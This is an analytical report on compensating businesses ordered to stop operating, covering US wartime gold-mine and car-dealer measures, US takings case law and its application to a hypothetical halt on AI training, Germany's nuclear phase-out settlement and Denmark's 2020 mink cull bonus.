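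The Board could help other industries in the same way. If a ban threatened serious damage to a local economy, the Board could certify the area or the industry as "distressed". Firms in that area or industry could then win war orders without being the lowest bidder and get financial help to convert to war production. The Board certified the whole washing-machine industry. In June 1942 the U.S. Congress went further for small firms by creating the Smaller War Plants Corporation, with $150 million in capital, to lend them money for conversion and arrange contracts. Congress also recognised that the government might have to pay small plants more per item than large ones.

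Substitute work is only useful to a firm whose equipment and staff can do it, and gold mines had little to convert. Board staff warned before the order that there was "virtually no possibility" of using the mines for war work. Homestake was a partial exception. Its sawmill supplied lumber for military installations, and the Board agreed to convert the mine's facilities, as The Dakota Scout recounts in *South Dakota wants feds to let U.S. mines back into global gold*. Idaho Maryland's workshops could repair mining machinery but could not mass-produce anything.

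Car dealers could not switch to war production either. They had bought cars that most people could no longer buy under rationing. Soon after rationing began, TIME reported that the average dealer was selling only 1 to 2 percent as many cars as a year earlier. Dealers in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, sold none in the first few weeks. The car maker Nash offered its dealers a loan of $10 a month for each car.

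Congress responded with the Murray-Patman Act of May 1942, whose terms appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 15.-Commerce and Trade*. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation could buy dealers' stock or lend against it only if many dealers were unlikely to sell their stock within six months. Any purchase or loan had to cover at least the dealer's reasonable cost, plus an allowance for expenses such as transport, storage and insurance. Once goods had been in stock for 18 months after rationing began, the dealer could receive the official retail price. If the Corporation had to sell goods it had lent against, and price controls kept it from recovering the full loan, the dealer did not owe the difference.

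Suppose a car cost a dealer $800 plus $60 to store and insure, and its official retail price was $1,000. If the Corporation agreed to help, the dealer could get at least $860 early on, or at least $1,000 after 18 months. The Act therefore protected dealers from an early loss and let those who waited recover their usual margin. The option to wait also reduced the pressure to sell, which suited a government trying to make its stock of cars last.

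The *General Cooling* case shows how much it mattered that this help was optional. The company, a Florida heating and cooling dealer, had borrowed against its rationed stoves in August 1942, then asked for the higher price after 18 months. The Corporation refused because the dealer had closed its business. The United States District Court for the Southern District of Florida upheld the refusal, noting that the original bill had "authorized and directed" the Corporation to help and that Congress had deleted "and directed" before passing it. The Act was meant to keep dealers in business, so a dealer that closed could lose its protection. A payment designed to make firms stop operating would have to be conditional on their closing.

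In Britain, meanwhile, closed firms could receive some compensation from the firms that stayed open, rather than from the Treasury. In 1941 the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for industry, began concentrating the production of many consumer goods in fewer factories. The firms that stayed open, known as "nucleus" firms, ran near full capacity, and the closed factories released their workers and floor space for war production. The ministry expected the firms to settle terms among themselves. A nucleus firm might make goods at an agreed price for a closed firm to sell under its own brand, or pay the closed firm a share of the extra profit.

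The money to compensate closed firms came from the savings of running fewer factories. Suppose two half-empty factories each cost £10,000 a year in rent, heating and management. If one closes and the other takes on all the work, total overheads might fall from £20,000 to £13,000. The firm still operating, called the nucleus firm, could pay its closed partner £4,000 and still be £3,000 better off. Arrangements like this depend on some firms continuing the restricted activity, because an order that stops every firm in an industry leaves none with extra profit to share.

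### When a restriction becomes a taking

American courts still distinguish between occupying property and restricting its use, but the Supreme Court has added several tests since 1958.

Most restrictions fall under the test in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Courts weigh the economic harm to the owner, how far the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action. A physical occupation is more likely to count as a taking than a rule that adjusts "the benefits and burdens of economic life". In *Penn Central*, the city had refused, to protect a landmark, to let the owners of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than fifty storeys above the station. The Court compared the owners' loss with the value of the whole property, not just the airspace above the station, and ruled against them.

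Owners often lose under this test even when the harm is severe. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), which the *Penn Central* majority cited with approval, Los Angeles closed a brickyard that the growing city had surrounded. The owner said the closure would cut his land's value from about $800,000 to $60,000, but he received no compensation. The facts closely resemble Michelman's imagined brickworks.

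*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) created an exception for a total loss. A developer had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and the state then banned building on them. The Court held that a rule removing all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. Justice Scalia added that owners of other kinds of property, especially goods held for sale, should expect that a new regulation might make their property worthless.

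In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners argued that a temporary ban on building around Lake Tahoe deprived their land of all value while it lasted. The ban ran for 32 months, slightly less time than L-208. The Court refused to treat it as an automatic taking, because land regains its value when a ban ends, and said that courts should normally apply the *Penn Central* test. But it suggested that a ban of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

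Courts treat physical intrusions much more strictly. A California regulation let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking however brief the visits, because the state had given outsiders a right to enter. The Court made an exception for many health and safety inspections, particularly those that a business accepts as a condition of a permit. It had already held that the strict rule covers movable goods in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where the government had required growers to hand over part of their raisin crop.

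The pandemic tested both lines of cases. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), businesses challenged the Pennsylvania governor's order closing firms that did not provide essential goods or services. The state's supreme court relied on *Tahoe-Sierra* and found no taking, since the closure was temporary and aimed to protect public health. Most courts elsewhere reached similar results. Closed businesses had the same basic problem as the gold mines, because the government had stopped their work without taking possession of their property.

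Some landlords did better when they challenged the federal eviction moratorium, which prevented them from removing many tenants who had not paid rent. In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the landlords had a plausible claim for a physical taking, because the order made them keep tenants they would otherwise have had the right to remove. The court revived the case but did not award any money. Courts have disagreed on this point. One federal appeals court had allowed a similar claim in Minnesota, but another rejected one in Los Angeles, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the Los Angeles case in 2025.

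In *Darby*, the government also used an argument that the gold-mine owners had faced in 1956. It said it owed no compensation because the moratorium exceeded the agency's legal powers. The appeals court rejected this because officials had issued the order in the course of their normal duties and in a good-faith attempt to apply a statute. If that reasoning holds, a company can obey a questionable federal order without automatically losing its claim for payment.

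### What a training halt would trigger

No court has applied these tests to an order to stop training AI models. The government could probably avoid paying most compensation with a well-drafted halt, but not with a seizure.

An order that forbids training but lets companies use the same chips for inference would leave them with valuable property. If a ban on training cut a data centre's value from $10 billion to $6 billion, the 40 per cent loss would be far smaller than the brickyard owner's. The company might reply that the relevant property is its unfinished model, which the order makes worthless. Courts would then have to decide whether to judge the model separately or as part of the business, as the Supreme Court had to choose between the airspace and the station in *Penn Central*. That decision suggests that they would consider the business as a whole.

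Companies would have a better claim if they had to leave their chips completely idle. The Court's reasoning in *Tahoe-Sierra* depends on the property recovering its value, and chips age much faster than land. Suppose a company buys $6 billion worth of chips that lose their value evenly over three years. After 32 months of idleness they would be worth about $670 million, and lifting the order would not restore the rest. The company could plausibly argue that a temporary order had caused a mostly permanent loss. The government could respond that the company was free to sell the chips, if the order allowed sales, or, as Scalia suggested, that an owner of commercial equipment takes the risk of new regulation.

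The other *Penn Central* factors could favor either side. A company could more easily argue that it had reasonably expected to use its chips if it bought them before any serious talk of a halt than if it kept buying during a public debate about one. *Central Eureka* would help the government, but Justice Burton's opinion relied heavily on the war. A peacetime order would need a strong public-safety case to be treated as favorably, and that case would be harder to make if the danger were still speculative.

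Even a fairly good claim might do little to encourage compliance. Suppose the company has a 10 per cent chance of winning $5 billion, ten years after the order. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that chance is worth about $300 million when the company decides whether to obey. Because Congress can pay more than the Constitution requires, the government could offer a smaller but certain payment much sooner, on the condition that the company stops.

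A claim for compensation would not usually delay the halt either. The Supreme Court has held that an owner generally cannot block an authorised taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards. Companies that wanted to keep training would do better to argue that the government had no power to issue the order. In 1952 the Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because he lacked legal authority. A halt based on a clear statute would therefore be much harder to stop than one based on a president's general powers.

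If the government seized the chips, it would almost certainly have to pay. *Horne* would bring them under the rule for physical takings, and even a short seizure would count. Compensation normally reflects the market value of what the government takes, not the profits the owner hoped to earn. If the chips would fetch $2 billion and the company had expected to make $5 billion from the model it was training on them, it should expect about $2 billion.

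Some orders would fall between a ban and a seizure. The 1956 comparison between silk and pulpwood suggests that ordering companies to hold their chips until the government chooses a buyer could be a taking, because the companies would be keeping the chips for the government's use. A rule that only bans one use and leaves the owner free to sell looks more like L-208. But the line is not sharp. A month after issuing L-208, the Board required mines to get permission before selling certain machinery, and the Supreme Court still found no taking.

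Enforcing a shutdown order can also raise a takings problem. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Court held that a law forcing a landlord to accept a cable company's equipment was a taking, even though the equipment took up very little space. It distinguished this from requiring landlords to install their own smoke detectors. A government that wants monitoring devices in data centres could therefore reduce its legal risk by ordering companies to buy and own them. Inspections would be safest as a condition of an operating licence, provided they were closely related to the risk the licence addressed and were not excessive.

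Inspectors would also need to know how companies use their computers, and forcing companies to reveal this could itself be a taking. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that AI companies are especially likely to make this argument because they rely on trade secrets to protect their model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and much of their technical know-how. They do so because copyright and patents often don't cover these things. A trade secret loses its legal protection once the public knows it.

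The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data to register their products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that the agency could not use data submitted while the law promised secrecy to approve competitors' products without compensation. Beyond this, the law is unsettled. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law requiring disclosure of tobacco ingredients, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret destroyed all its value and was automatically a taking. The other would have reserved that rule for land and applied the *Penn Central* test.

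The AI company xAI made this argument in December 2025, when it sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. A federal court refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any actual secret, and xAI appealed. The ruling gives little support to a government that wants detailed records of training runs, since those records could easily contain real secrets.

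A government could avoid much of this trouble by having inspectors read the records without publishing them, because the secrets would keep most of their value. Musser suggests that a government that might need to publish some records later should not promise permanent secrecy when it collects them, though scholars disagree about how much protection this gives. Musser also recommends letting companies claim compensation outside the courts. The pesticide law sent disputes over the value of data to arbitration first, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The Massachusetts law had no such procedure, and the court that reviewed it struck down the entire statute. For a training halt, an arbitration fund might be a small expense compared with the harm of inspectors losing access to the records they need to tell whether training has stopped.

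## German nuclear closures and the 2021 settlement

The owners of America's gold mines waited almost sixteen years for a decision and received no compensation. Germany's nuclear operators also had to close plants without payment in 2011, but ten years later the government agreed to pay them almost €2.5 billion. Most of this money compensated them for losing rights the government had granted in 2002, when it first negotiated an end to nuclear power.

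### A phase-out paid for in electricity

On 14 June 2000, the federal government and the power companies agreed on how long existing reactors could run and on arrangements for nuclear waste and jobs (Bundesregierung, 2000). Parliament wrote the main points into law in 2002. The law gave each plant an allowance of electricity that it could still generate, instead of a closing date, and the plant had to close once its owner had used this up. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), the allowances came to about 2,623 terawatt-hours (TWh), or some 262 years of output from a single reactor. Officials had based them on a working life of 32 years per plant, long enough for owners to recover their investment and make a reasonable profit.

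The allowances were relief in kind for the loss of the right to run the reactors indefinitely, and they cost the treasury nothing. Owners could transfer them, normally from older plants to newer ones. For example, if an old reactor had 10 TWh left, about a year's output, but needed €200 million of repairs, its owner could close it at once and run a newer reactor for an extra year instead.

Trading allowances could also keep an old reactor open. RWE bought 4.8 TWh of unused generating allowance from E.ON's Stade plant, which had shut down in 2003. That was enough to run a reactor the size of RWE's Biblis A, one of the oldest in the country, for about six months.

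RWE's plant at Mülheim-Kärlich had already shut for good, but the company was still applying for a licence to operate it and claiming damages from the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. RWE dropped both the application and the claim in return for an electricity generation allowance that it could use at other plants. It still had 99 TWh of this allowance left in August 2011.

The bargain won a good deal of acceptance. When the companies later went to the Constitutional Court, they challenged the faster closures of 2011 but not the basic decision of 2002. But the allowances gave them little reason to close reactors quickly, because with no final date, an owner could leave a reactor idle for years without losing any of its allowance. The Krümmel reactor, run by the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall, was out of service in 2011 and still had 88 TWh left, about two-thirds of the unused allowances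 of all the reactors that closed that summer.

The bargain also didn't last. A new government took office after the 2009 election, and in autumn 2010 parliament granted the plants another 1,804 TWh, an average of twelve more years each. The extension benefited owners who still had a working reactor, but a company that had closed one early could not get those years back. E.ON and RWE later argued in court that Biblis A would have shut by the middle of 2011 without the extension. The relief had won the companies' consent to a slow phase-out but gave them no reason to defend it once a government offered better terms.

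### Eight reactors close without payment

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted down. Three days later Chancellor Merkel's government announced a three-month standstill for Germany's seven oldest reactors and Krümmel. A law that took effect on 6 August immediately ended these eight reactors' right to produce power and set staggered closing dates for the other nine, running to the end of 2022. Parliament also cancelled the whole extension of 2010 and offered no compensation for any of these measures.

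Compensation therefore did not affect whether or when the eight reactors stopped. Their owners could hardly have defied the order anyway, because a large reactor feeds the public grid and needs a licence and constant official supervision, so nobody could run one in secret. Defying the order would have earned a company almost nothing, even though closure might cost it hundreds of millions of euros.

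### The duty to sue at once

Three companies claimed damages for the three-month standstill alone.

| Company | Claim | First went to court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWE | €235 million | April 2011 | Courts found the order unlawful, but RWE later gave up its claim |
| E.ON | €380 million | Early 2014 | Claim failed in 2016 |
| EnBW | €261 million | December 2014 | Claim failed in April 2016 |

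RWE successfully challenged the legality of the Biblis reactors' closure. An administrative court in Kassel found that the state government of Hesse, acting on federal instructions, had closed the reactors without the required hearing and justification, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Legal disputes over the nuclear phase-out*. DW's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim* reports that the federal administrative court upheld the ruling.

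EnBW then argued that the same reasoning applied to its own two reactors. A court in Bonn dismissed the claim because EnBW had not used every legal means to prevent the loss when the standstill began. DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* (2016) reports that the judge cited an April 2011 press release in which the company doubted that the standstill was legal but said it would not contest it in court. E.ON lost for the same reason.

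RWE's reactors also stood idle during the standstill, so the courts penalised EnBW and E.ON for failing to sue, not for complying. A company could comply fully and still protect its claim, but only if it challenged the order in court. This rule is awkward for a government that hopes to avoid litigation, because the companies that cause it the least trouble end up worst off.

There are still good reasons for the rule. EnBW's claim comes to about €87 million a month. If it had sued at once and a court had lifted the order after one month, it would have avoided about €174 million of the loss. A company that could safely wait would have less reason to limit the damage. It could let others pay for the test case, as EnBW did when it sued more than three years after the standstill and cited RWE's victories. Officials also need to know that an order is defective while they can still correct it.

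The rule is harder to defend when a company has strong reasons to keep quiet. In March 2011, large numbers of Germans were protesting against nuclear power, and a utility that sued to restart an old reactor risked looking reckless, much as a gold-mine owner seeking an injunction in wartime risked looking unpatriotic. EnBW's decision not to sue may have been politically sensible, but it proved legally expensive. After these rulings, a competent lawyer would advise a company to sue in the first few days, whatever it thought of the policy. A government could avoid this by agreeing in writing that companies that obey may bring their claims later.

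The Constitutional Court ruled similarly on legislation in December 2016. It held that owners who think a restriction is disproportionate must challenge the restriction itself and may not accept it and seek compensation instead.

RWE's claim ended in a separate bargain over nuclear waste. In April 2016, people close to the case thought RWE was likely to settle for less than the €235 million it claimed. That December, RWE, E.ON, EnBW, Vattenfall and Munich's municipal utility wrote to the parties in parliament offering to drop about 20 lawsuits. *Atomkraftbetreiber kündigen Klagerücknahmen an* (2016), a statement from the Social Democrats in parliament (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion), confirms that the offer covered the suits over the standstill. RWE therefore seems to have received no separate payment for Biblis, despite having won on the law.

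The companies instead received a limit on their costs. Under Bundesrepublik Deutschland's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag*, a contract of 26 June 2017, they withdrew specified lawsuits at their own expense, and the state permanently took over their duty to store nuclear waste and pay for its storage. A week later they transferred €24.1 billion to a public waste fund, including €6.8 billion from RWE. If storage costs more than the fund can cover, the companies will not have to pay the difference.

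The lawsuits the utilities dropped probably did little to win these terms. Clean Energy Wire's *Utilities relinquish compensation claims*, which summarises a Spiegel report, puts their value at €600 million to €800 million, a small sum beside the €24.1 billion. EnBW and E.ON had also just lost theirs in court. The companies gave up their weakest claims but kept those that could still bring in large sums. The anti-nuclear group Ausgestrahlt called the offer little more than a public relations exercise because they were still seeking €12 billion for the permanent closures, according to DW's *Insincere offer from nuclear utilities?* (2016).

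### What the Constitutional Court required

The remaining claims rested on the right to property in the German constitution. In its 2016 judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state expropriates property only when it takes it from the owner and acquires it for itself or for someone else. Expropriation always requires compensation, but a law that limits what owners may do with their property is not expropriation, even if it makes the property almost worthless. Because the state had not acquired any reactors, the companies had no automatic right to compensation.

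The reasoning so far resembles the American decision on the gold mines, but German law also requires a limit on property to be proportionate. Parliament must weigh the public benefit against the burden on owners, respect reasonable reliance on earlier law and treat similar owners alike. If a limit would otherwise be too harsh, Parliament can grant exemptions, allow a transition period or, in exceptional cases, pay compensation.

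The closures passed most of this test. The judges gave parliament unusually wide freedom over nuclear power because of its extreme risks and the unsolved problem of waste. They also accepted that parliament could respond to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed nothing new about the safety of German reactors. With such a high-risk technology, a change in how much risk the public would tolerate could be enough to justify the response.

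Parliament could cancel the 2010 extension without paying for the lost electricity, because the companies had done nothing to earn the extra years and had not held them long enough to reorganise their business around them. This was by far the most valuable part of the ruling for the state. At the unit price the government later agreed for other allowances, compensation for the lost 1,804 TWh would have cost about €60 billion.

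The court found that two smaller losses did need a remedy.

One problem was that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use all of their 2002 allowances. The fixed closing dates would leave Vattenfall with about 46 TWh unused and RWE with 36 to 42 TWh, each roughly four years of a reactor's output. E.ON and EnBW would have more than enough time to use theirs. The judges saw no good reason for the difference. They noted that Krümmel had operated for only about 27 years, although the law was supposed to give every plant roughly 32.

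The 2002 allowances also deserved more protection than the extension because they were a form of compensation. Parliament had granted them to make the original phase-out fair, and the companies had planned around them. RWE's claim was especially strong because its surplus came mainly from the Mülheim-Kärlich allowances, which it had received in exchange for dropping a lawsuit. The state had used allowances to win the companies' consent, so it could not make them worthless without offering something else.

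The other loss was frustrated investment. Companies had spent money on their reactors relying on the extension, and parliament made that spending worthless within months. The court protected only investments made between 28 October 2010, when the Bundestag voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of the standstill. A company that started spending in 2009, when the governing parties had promised longer operating lives but not yet legislated for them, did so at its own risk.

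These dates limit moral hazard because a company could not increase its claim by investing after it knew a halt was likely. If a company spent €30 million in 2009, €50 million in January 2011 and €40 million in April 2011, all to prepare for the longer operating life, only the €50 million could qualify.

Parliament had until 30 June 2018 to remedy both losses. It could let some reactors run longer, ensure that companies could sell their spare allowances on reasonable terms, or pay compensation. Compensation had to be adequate but could be less than the full value of what the companies had lost. The closing dates remained in force in the meantime, so the companies' partial victory did not delay any closures.

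### A compensation law that never took effect

Parliament passed a compensation law in July 2018, just after the deadline. The government expected to pay up to €1 billion, but the companies would not have known the exact sum until 2023, as World Nuclear News reported. Unusually, the law would take effect only when the European Commission approved the payments or stated "in a binding manner" that they did not need its approval under state aid rules.

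The Commission's competition department sent an informal letter suggesting that approval was unnecessary. The environment ministry treated this as binding and announced that the law was in force. Vattenfall's nuclear companies complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which agreed with them in its *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020). The court held that the letter was not binding, so the law had never taken effect. It added that the law would not have cured the original violation even if it had taken effect. Almost four years after winning part of their case, the companies still had no valid law under which to claim compensation.

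By then the companies were also in dispute with each other. Vattenfall had unused allowances, and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary, PreussenElektra, had reactors that could use them. In 2016 the court had expected E.ON to account for at least two-thirds of the demand for spare allowances and therefore to largely set their price, which is roughly what happened. The most PreussenElektra would pay for Vattenfall's allowances was €13.92 per megawatt-hour (MWh), which was also the least Vattenfall would accept. PreussenElektra had also taken Vattenfall's nuclear subsidiary to court in Hamburg.

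### How the settlement worked

The companies and the government reached a deal in March 2021. According to the Bundesregierung's *Energy shift*, the companies would receive about €2.428 billion, end all proceedings over the phase-out, and bring no new ones. The environment ministry (BMUV) published the contract, which contains the exact terms, as *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag* (2021).

| Company | For unused allowances (€ million) | For frustrated investment (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
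|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | – | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | – | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON | – | 42.5 | 42.5 |

About 94 per cent of the money was for allowances dating from 2002. The two sides agreed a price of €33.22 per MWh, which they derived from market conditions at the time. RWE had 25.9 TWh of unusable allowance, or 25.9 million MWh, so its share works out as follows:

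25,900,000 × €33.22 = €860,398,000

€860,398,000 + €20,000,000 for frustrated investment = €880,398,000

All 25.9 TWh for which RWE was compensated came from the allowance for Mülheim-Kärlich, a plant that the 2011 law did not close. Almost all of the payment to RWE was therefore for an allowance it had received nearly twenty years earlier in return for dropping a separate lawsuit about that plant.

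The state paid Vattenfall the full €33.22 per MWh for about 35.4 TWh that nobody would use. PreussenElektra bought another 13 TWh at the €13.92 per MWh it preferred, and the state paid Vattenfall the remaining €19.30 per MWh, or €250.9 million. Vattenfall therefore received the same price for each unit whether or not PreussenElektra used it. The gap between €13.92 and €33.22 supports the court's view that a company with only one or two possible buyers could not expect a fair price.

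E.ON gained more from the settlement than its €42.5 million, because the company that operated Krümmel also had to refund what PreussenElektra had paid for 39 TWh of allowances since 2019. E.ON bore part of the cost of that refund because it owned half of the company.

The companies had asked for far more. Clean Energy Wire put their possible constitutional claims at over €15 billion, of which the settlement is about 16 per cent. Vattenfall had sought almost €4.7 billion in an international investment arbitration and received about 30 per cent of that. Most of the difference probably reflects the 2016 ruling that the state owed nothing for the electricity allowed under the cancelled extension. Opening claims are also partly bargaining positions, so these percentages don't show that the companies settled cheaply. The payments also covered any interest the companies might have claimed for the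 ten years since the closures.

The government made the money conditional on an end to litigation. No company could collect until it had filed the declarations needed to end its own cases, and Vattenfall had to ask the arbitration tribunal to close its case. The companies also promised not to challenge the new compensation law, support anyone else who did, or start another investment arbitration over it. A company that broke these promises would have to return its whole payment, €880 million in RWE's case, with interest.

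### What the money could have changed

The settlement came ten years too late to affect the first closures. The prospect of compensation probably did not matter in 2011 either, because the law offered none and the companies could not know how the courts would rule. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, even a guaranteed payment of €880 million in 2021 would have been worth only about €655 million in 2011.

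The deal may have made early closure slightly less likely for the reactors still running in 2021. Under the contract, PreussenElektra obtained almost 24 TWh of extra allowances for its plants, and EnBW could draw up to 2 TWh for its Neckarwestheim 2 reactor. Without these, some plants might have used up their allowances and shut down before their legal closing dates.

The payment ended the litigation and also seems to have brought some real acceptance. Vattenfall's chief executive welcomed the end of "costly and time-consuming disputes", and RWE called the settlement final and said it considered the phase-out irreversible.

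If the 2011 law had included compensation for the two losses that the court later identified, the companies would have lost their best arguments. They might still have sued over the cancelled extension, which was worth far more, but with less chance of success. Parliament passed the law within months of the accident, and better planning might have saved the state up to €2.3 billion, most of what it later paid. The court pointed out that parliament could have arranged the closing dates so that RWE and Vattenfall used up their allowances, without moving the final date for the whole phase-out.

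Payment probably did not make the halt last. The negotiated phase-out of 2002, which compensated the companies with allowances to generate electricity, lasted eight years before parliament reversed it in their favour. The closures of 2011 stood for ten years before the companies received any compensation. This comparison is weak evidence about payment in general, because Fukushima had changed German politics in between, but it does show that compensated companies may not object to a reversal.

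The 2021 contract required a company to repay the money if it went back to court, but not if it restarted a reactor after a change in the law or lobbied for such a change. During the energy crisis of 2022, parliament let the last three reactors run until April 2023, three and a half months past the shutdown date that the contract had reaffirmed.

Demolition has probably done more to make the closures permanent. German law requires owners to dismantle closed plants, and in January 2026 RWE brought down the last cooling tower at Biblis (RWE 2026). A future parliament could make nuclear power legal again, but RWE would have to build a new plant to benefit.

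## Payments conditional on stopping in Denmark and Japan

Germany paid its utilities ten years after the first reactors closed. Denmark and Japan said beforehand that they would pay only businesses that stopped, and at first they had little or no legal power to punish those that refused. If conditional payments matter most where enforcement is weak, their effect should be visible among Danish mink farmers in November 2020 and Japanese restaurants during the pandemic.

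### A cull without a law behind it

Denmark had about 1,100 mink farms in 2020, and the number infected with the coronavirus rose from 41 on 1 October to 207 on 4 November. Officials could order the culling of infected herds and of healthy herds within 7.8 kilometres of them. By 2 November this covered an estimated 460 farms, according to the European Commission. Officials had no power to order a cull on the other 640 or so.

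On 4 November 2020, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced at a live televised press conference that all of Denmark's mink had to be culled, including the breeding animals. Scientists had found a mutated virus in mink that they feared would make future vaccines less effective. None of the ministers at the press conference mentioned that the government needed a new law to cull healthy herds outside the zones. The public learned this on 8 November. Parliament passed the law on 21 December, and it took effect on 20 January 2021.

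Minkkommissionen's *Granskningskommissionen om sagen om aflivning af mink Beretning* (2022), the report of a later parliamentary inquiry, describes the announcement as a very strong appeal to farmers, not an order. It adds that farmers understandably took it as an order, and calls it grossly misleading.

### The speed bonus

The government promised the tempo bonus at the same press conference. To earn it, a farmer had to kill the whole herd by the deadline. The terms changed within two weeks.

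| Offer | Deadline | Kroner per mink | Kroner for 10,000 mink |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offer, 4 November | Ten days, or five for herds under 7,500 | 20 | 200,000 |
| Political agreement, 16 November | 19 November | 30 | 300,000 |
| The same agreement, for seven northern municipalities | 12 November | 40 | 400,000 |

The northern deadline had already passed when the parties reached their agreement, but farmers there had been able to respond to the higher northern bonus because the food ministry had arranged it on 5 November and then announced it. The general increase from 20 to 30 kroner per mink came too late to influence most farmers who qualified. A farmer who had killed 10,000 mink by 10 November, expecting 200,000 kroner, received 100,000 more than expected.

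The increase also rewarded delay. On 15 November, the day before the first deadline was due to expire, the government announced that it expected to extend it, and then raised the payment as well. A farmer who had ignored the first offer could now earn more than the government had originally promised to the farmers who acted fastest. Offers that grow in this way give firms a reason to wait, although these farmers could hardly have counted on an increase.

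The bonus of 30 kroner (about €4) per mink was worth about 9 per cent of a typical Danish skin, which had sold for an average of about 333 kroner over the previous decade. It could plausibly have persuaded a farmer to kill a herd a week or two earlier, but on its own it could not have persuaded many to give up their breeding animals and, with them, the business.

Minkkommissionen found that the government had no legal basis for paying the bonus, even inside the zones. The bonus was neither compensation for a loss nor repayment of a cost, and officials had thought of it only the day before ministers approved it. The ministers did not discuss whether they had the authority to pay it. The inquiry concluded that a government must not promise people money without reservation when it has no authority to spend it.

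Farmers therefore acted on a promise that parliament could have refused to honour, and they did so well before they received any money. The budget heading that includes the bonus shows spending of only 4 million kroner in 2020 and almost 3.3 billion in 2021, according to *Spørgsmål nr. 1091 (Alm. del)* (2025), an answer to parliament from the food ministry (Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri). If the bonus sped up the cull, it was because farmers trusted the state to pay.

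### How quickly the farms stopped

DK Nyt reported that farmers and officials had killed 8.8 million mink on infected farms and in the surrounding zones by 16 November, out of roughly 14 million in Denmark. Some of those animals died before the bonus existed, because the cull in the zones began in October. The state could also compel farmers in the zones to act. The food agency gave no figure for farms outside the zones, where compliance would have been the best test of the bonus.

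The government expected to spend about 420 million kroner on the bonus. That equals 30 kroner for each of 14 million mink, so the government seems to have budgeted for almost every farmer to qualify. It made this forecast three days before the deadline, so the figure doesn't show how many farmers met it.

All the mink were dead by the beginning of February 2021, according to the European Commission, so any farmers who held out after the bonus expired gave up no later than about two weeks after the new law took effect. Without the dates on which individual farms culled their mink, it is impossible to tell whether a handful of farmers held out or a few hundred.

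Those dates would also allow two better comparisons. Farms with slightly fewer than 7,500 mink initially had five days to qualify, while slightly larger farms had ten. If the bonus drove the timing, the smaller farms should have finished earlier than their size alone would explain. Likewise, farms just inside the seven northern municipalities should have been more likely to finish by 12 November than farms just across the boundary.

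### Other reasons to cull

Many farmers thought they had no choice. On 6 November the food agency wrote to every mink farmer about what they "must" do, without distinguishing between farms inside and outside the zones. The Justice Ministry later concluded that the authorities' conduct had given farmers outside the zones reason to think the law required them to start killing their mink. Minkkommissionen reproduces this assessment in its second volume.

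Police added to the impression when they telephoned farmers between 6 and 8 November to arrange a count of their mink. Their script included a passage for owners who said no, and the Justice Ministry found that its wording could lead farmers to believe the authorities would force them. The national police agreed that the passage should not have been there. According to the inquiry, police were also in contact with eight farmers on 12 November, after the government had publicly admitted that it lacked the power to compel them.

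By then farmers could expect the cull to become compulsory. The government introduced its bill on 10 November and had enough votes for it by 16 November. The law firm DLA Piper explained to its clients in *Lovforslag vedrørende aflivning af mink forventes vedtaget i Folketinget* (2020) that offenders would face a fine or up to six months in prison. A farmer who refused in November could therefore expect to be forced to kill the same animals a few weeks later, without the bonus.

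Farmers had some reason to hope for a reprieve. Hansen points out in *Det danske minkerhverv* that the government's strategy for controlling the virus went through five phases. It killed infected herds in June, switched to containing the infection in July, and returned to killing in October. A farmer with a healthy herd might have gambled on another change, and the bonus made that gamble slightly more expensive.

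Fear of infection gave farmers a separate reason to stop. Investigators later traced half of the human infections in North Jutland to mink farms, and farmers' families were among the people most exposed. The government had restricted movement in the seven northern municipalities from 5 November. Even a farmer who did not fear the virus could expect a neighbour's herd to catch it, which would put the farmer's own herd in a zone where culling was compulsory.

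The season also mattered, because mink farmers normally kill and skin most of their animals in November, when the winter coat is ready, and keep a smaller number for breeding. The government was therefore asking them to kill most of the herd earlier than planned, and their main loss was the breeding animals, which they would otherwise have kept.

Belief in a binding order is probably the most important of these explanations for the first few days, because the letter, the telephone calls and the television announcement all suggested that the order was binding. This explanation is less convincing after 8 November. The bonus may have had its largest effect in the following week, when farmers knew that waiting was legal but would lose them money. A clear slowdown in culling after 8 November would suggest that the supposed order had mattered more than the money.

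The bonus also paid farmers for their labour. Minkkommissionen noted that the state could not realistically have killed so many animals in a reasonable time without the farmers' help. A government that needs firms to carry out a closure may have to pay for their work even if it could force them to stop.

### Full compensation, slowly

Much larger payments compensated farmers for the loss of their businesses. The agreement of 16 November promised to treat farmers as though the state had expropriated them and to compensate them fully, whether or not the law required it. It came three days before the bonus deadline, and ministers had spoken of compensation from the first day. Farmers who culled therefore had reason to expect more than the bonus, although they did not yet know what "full" compensation would mean.

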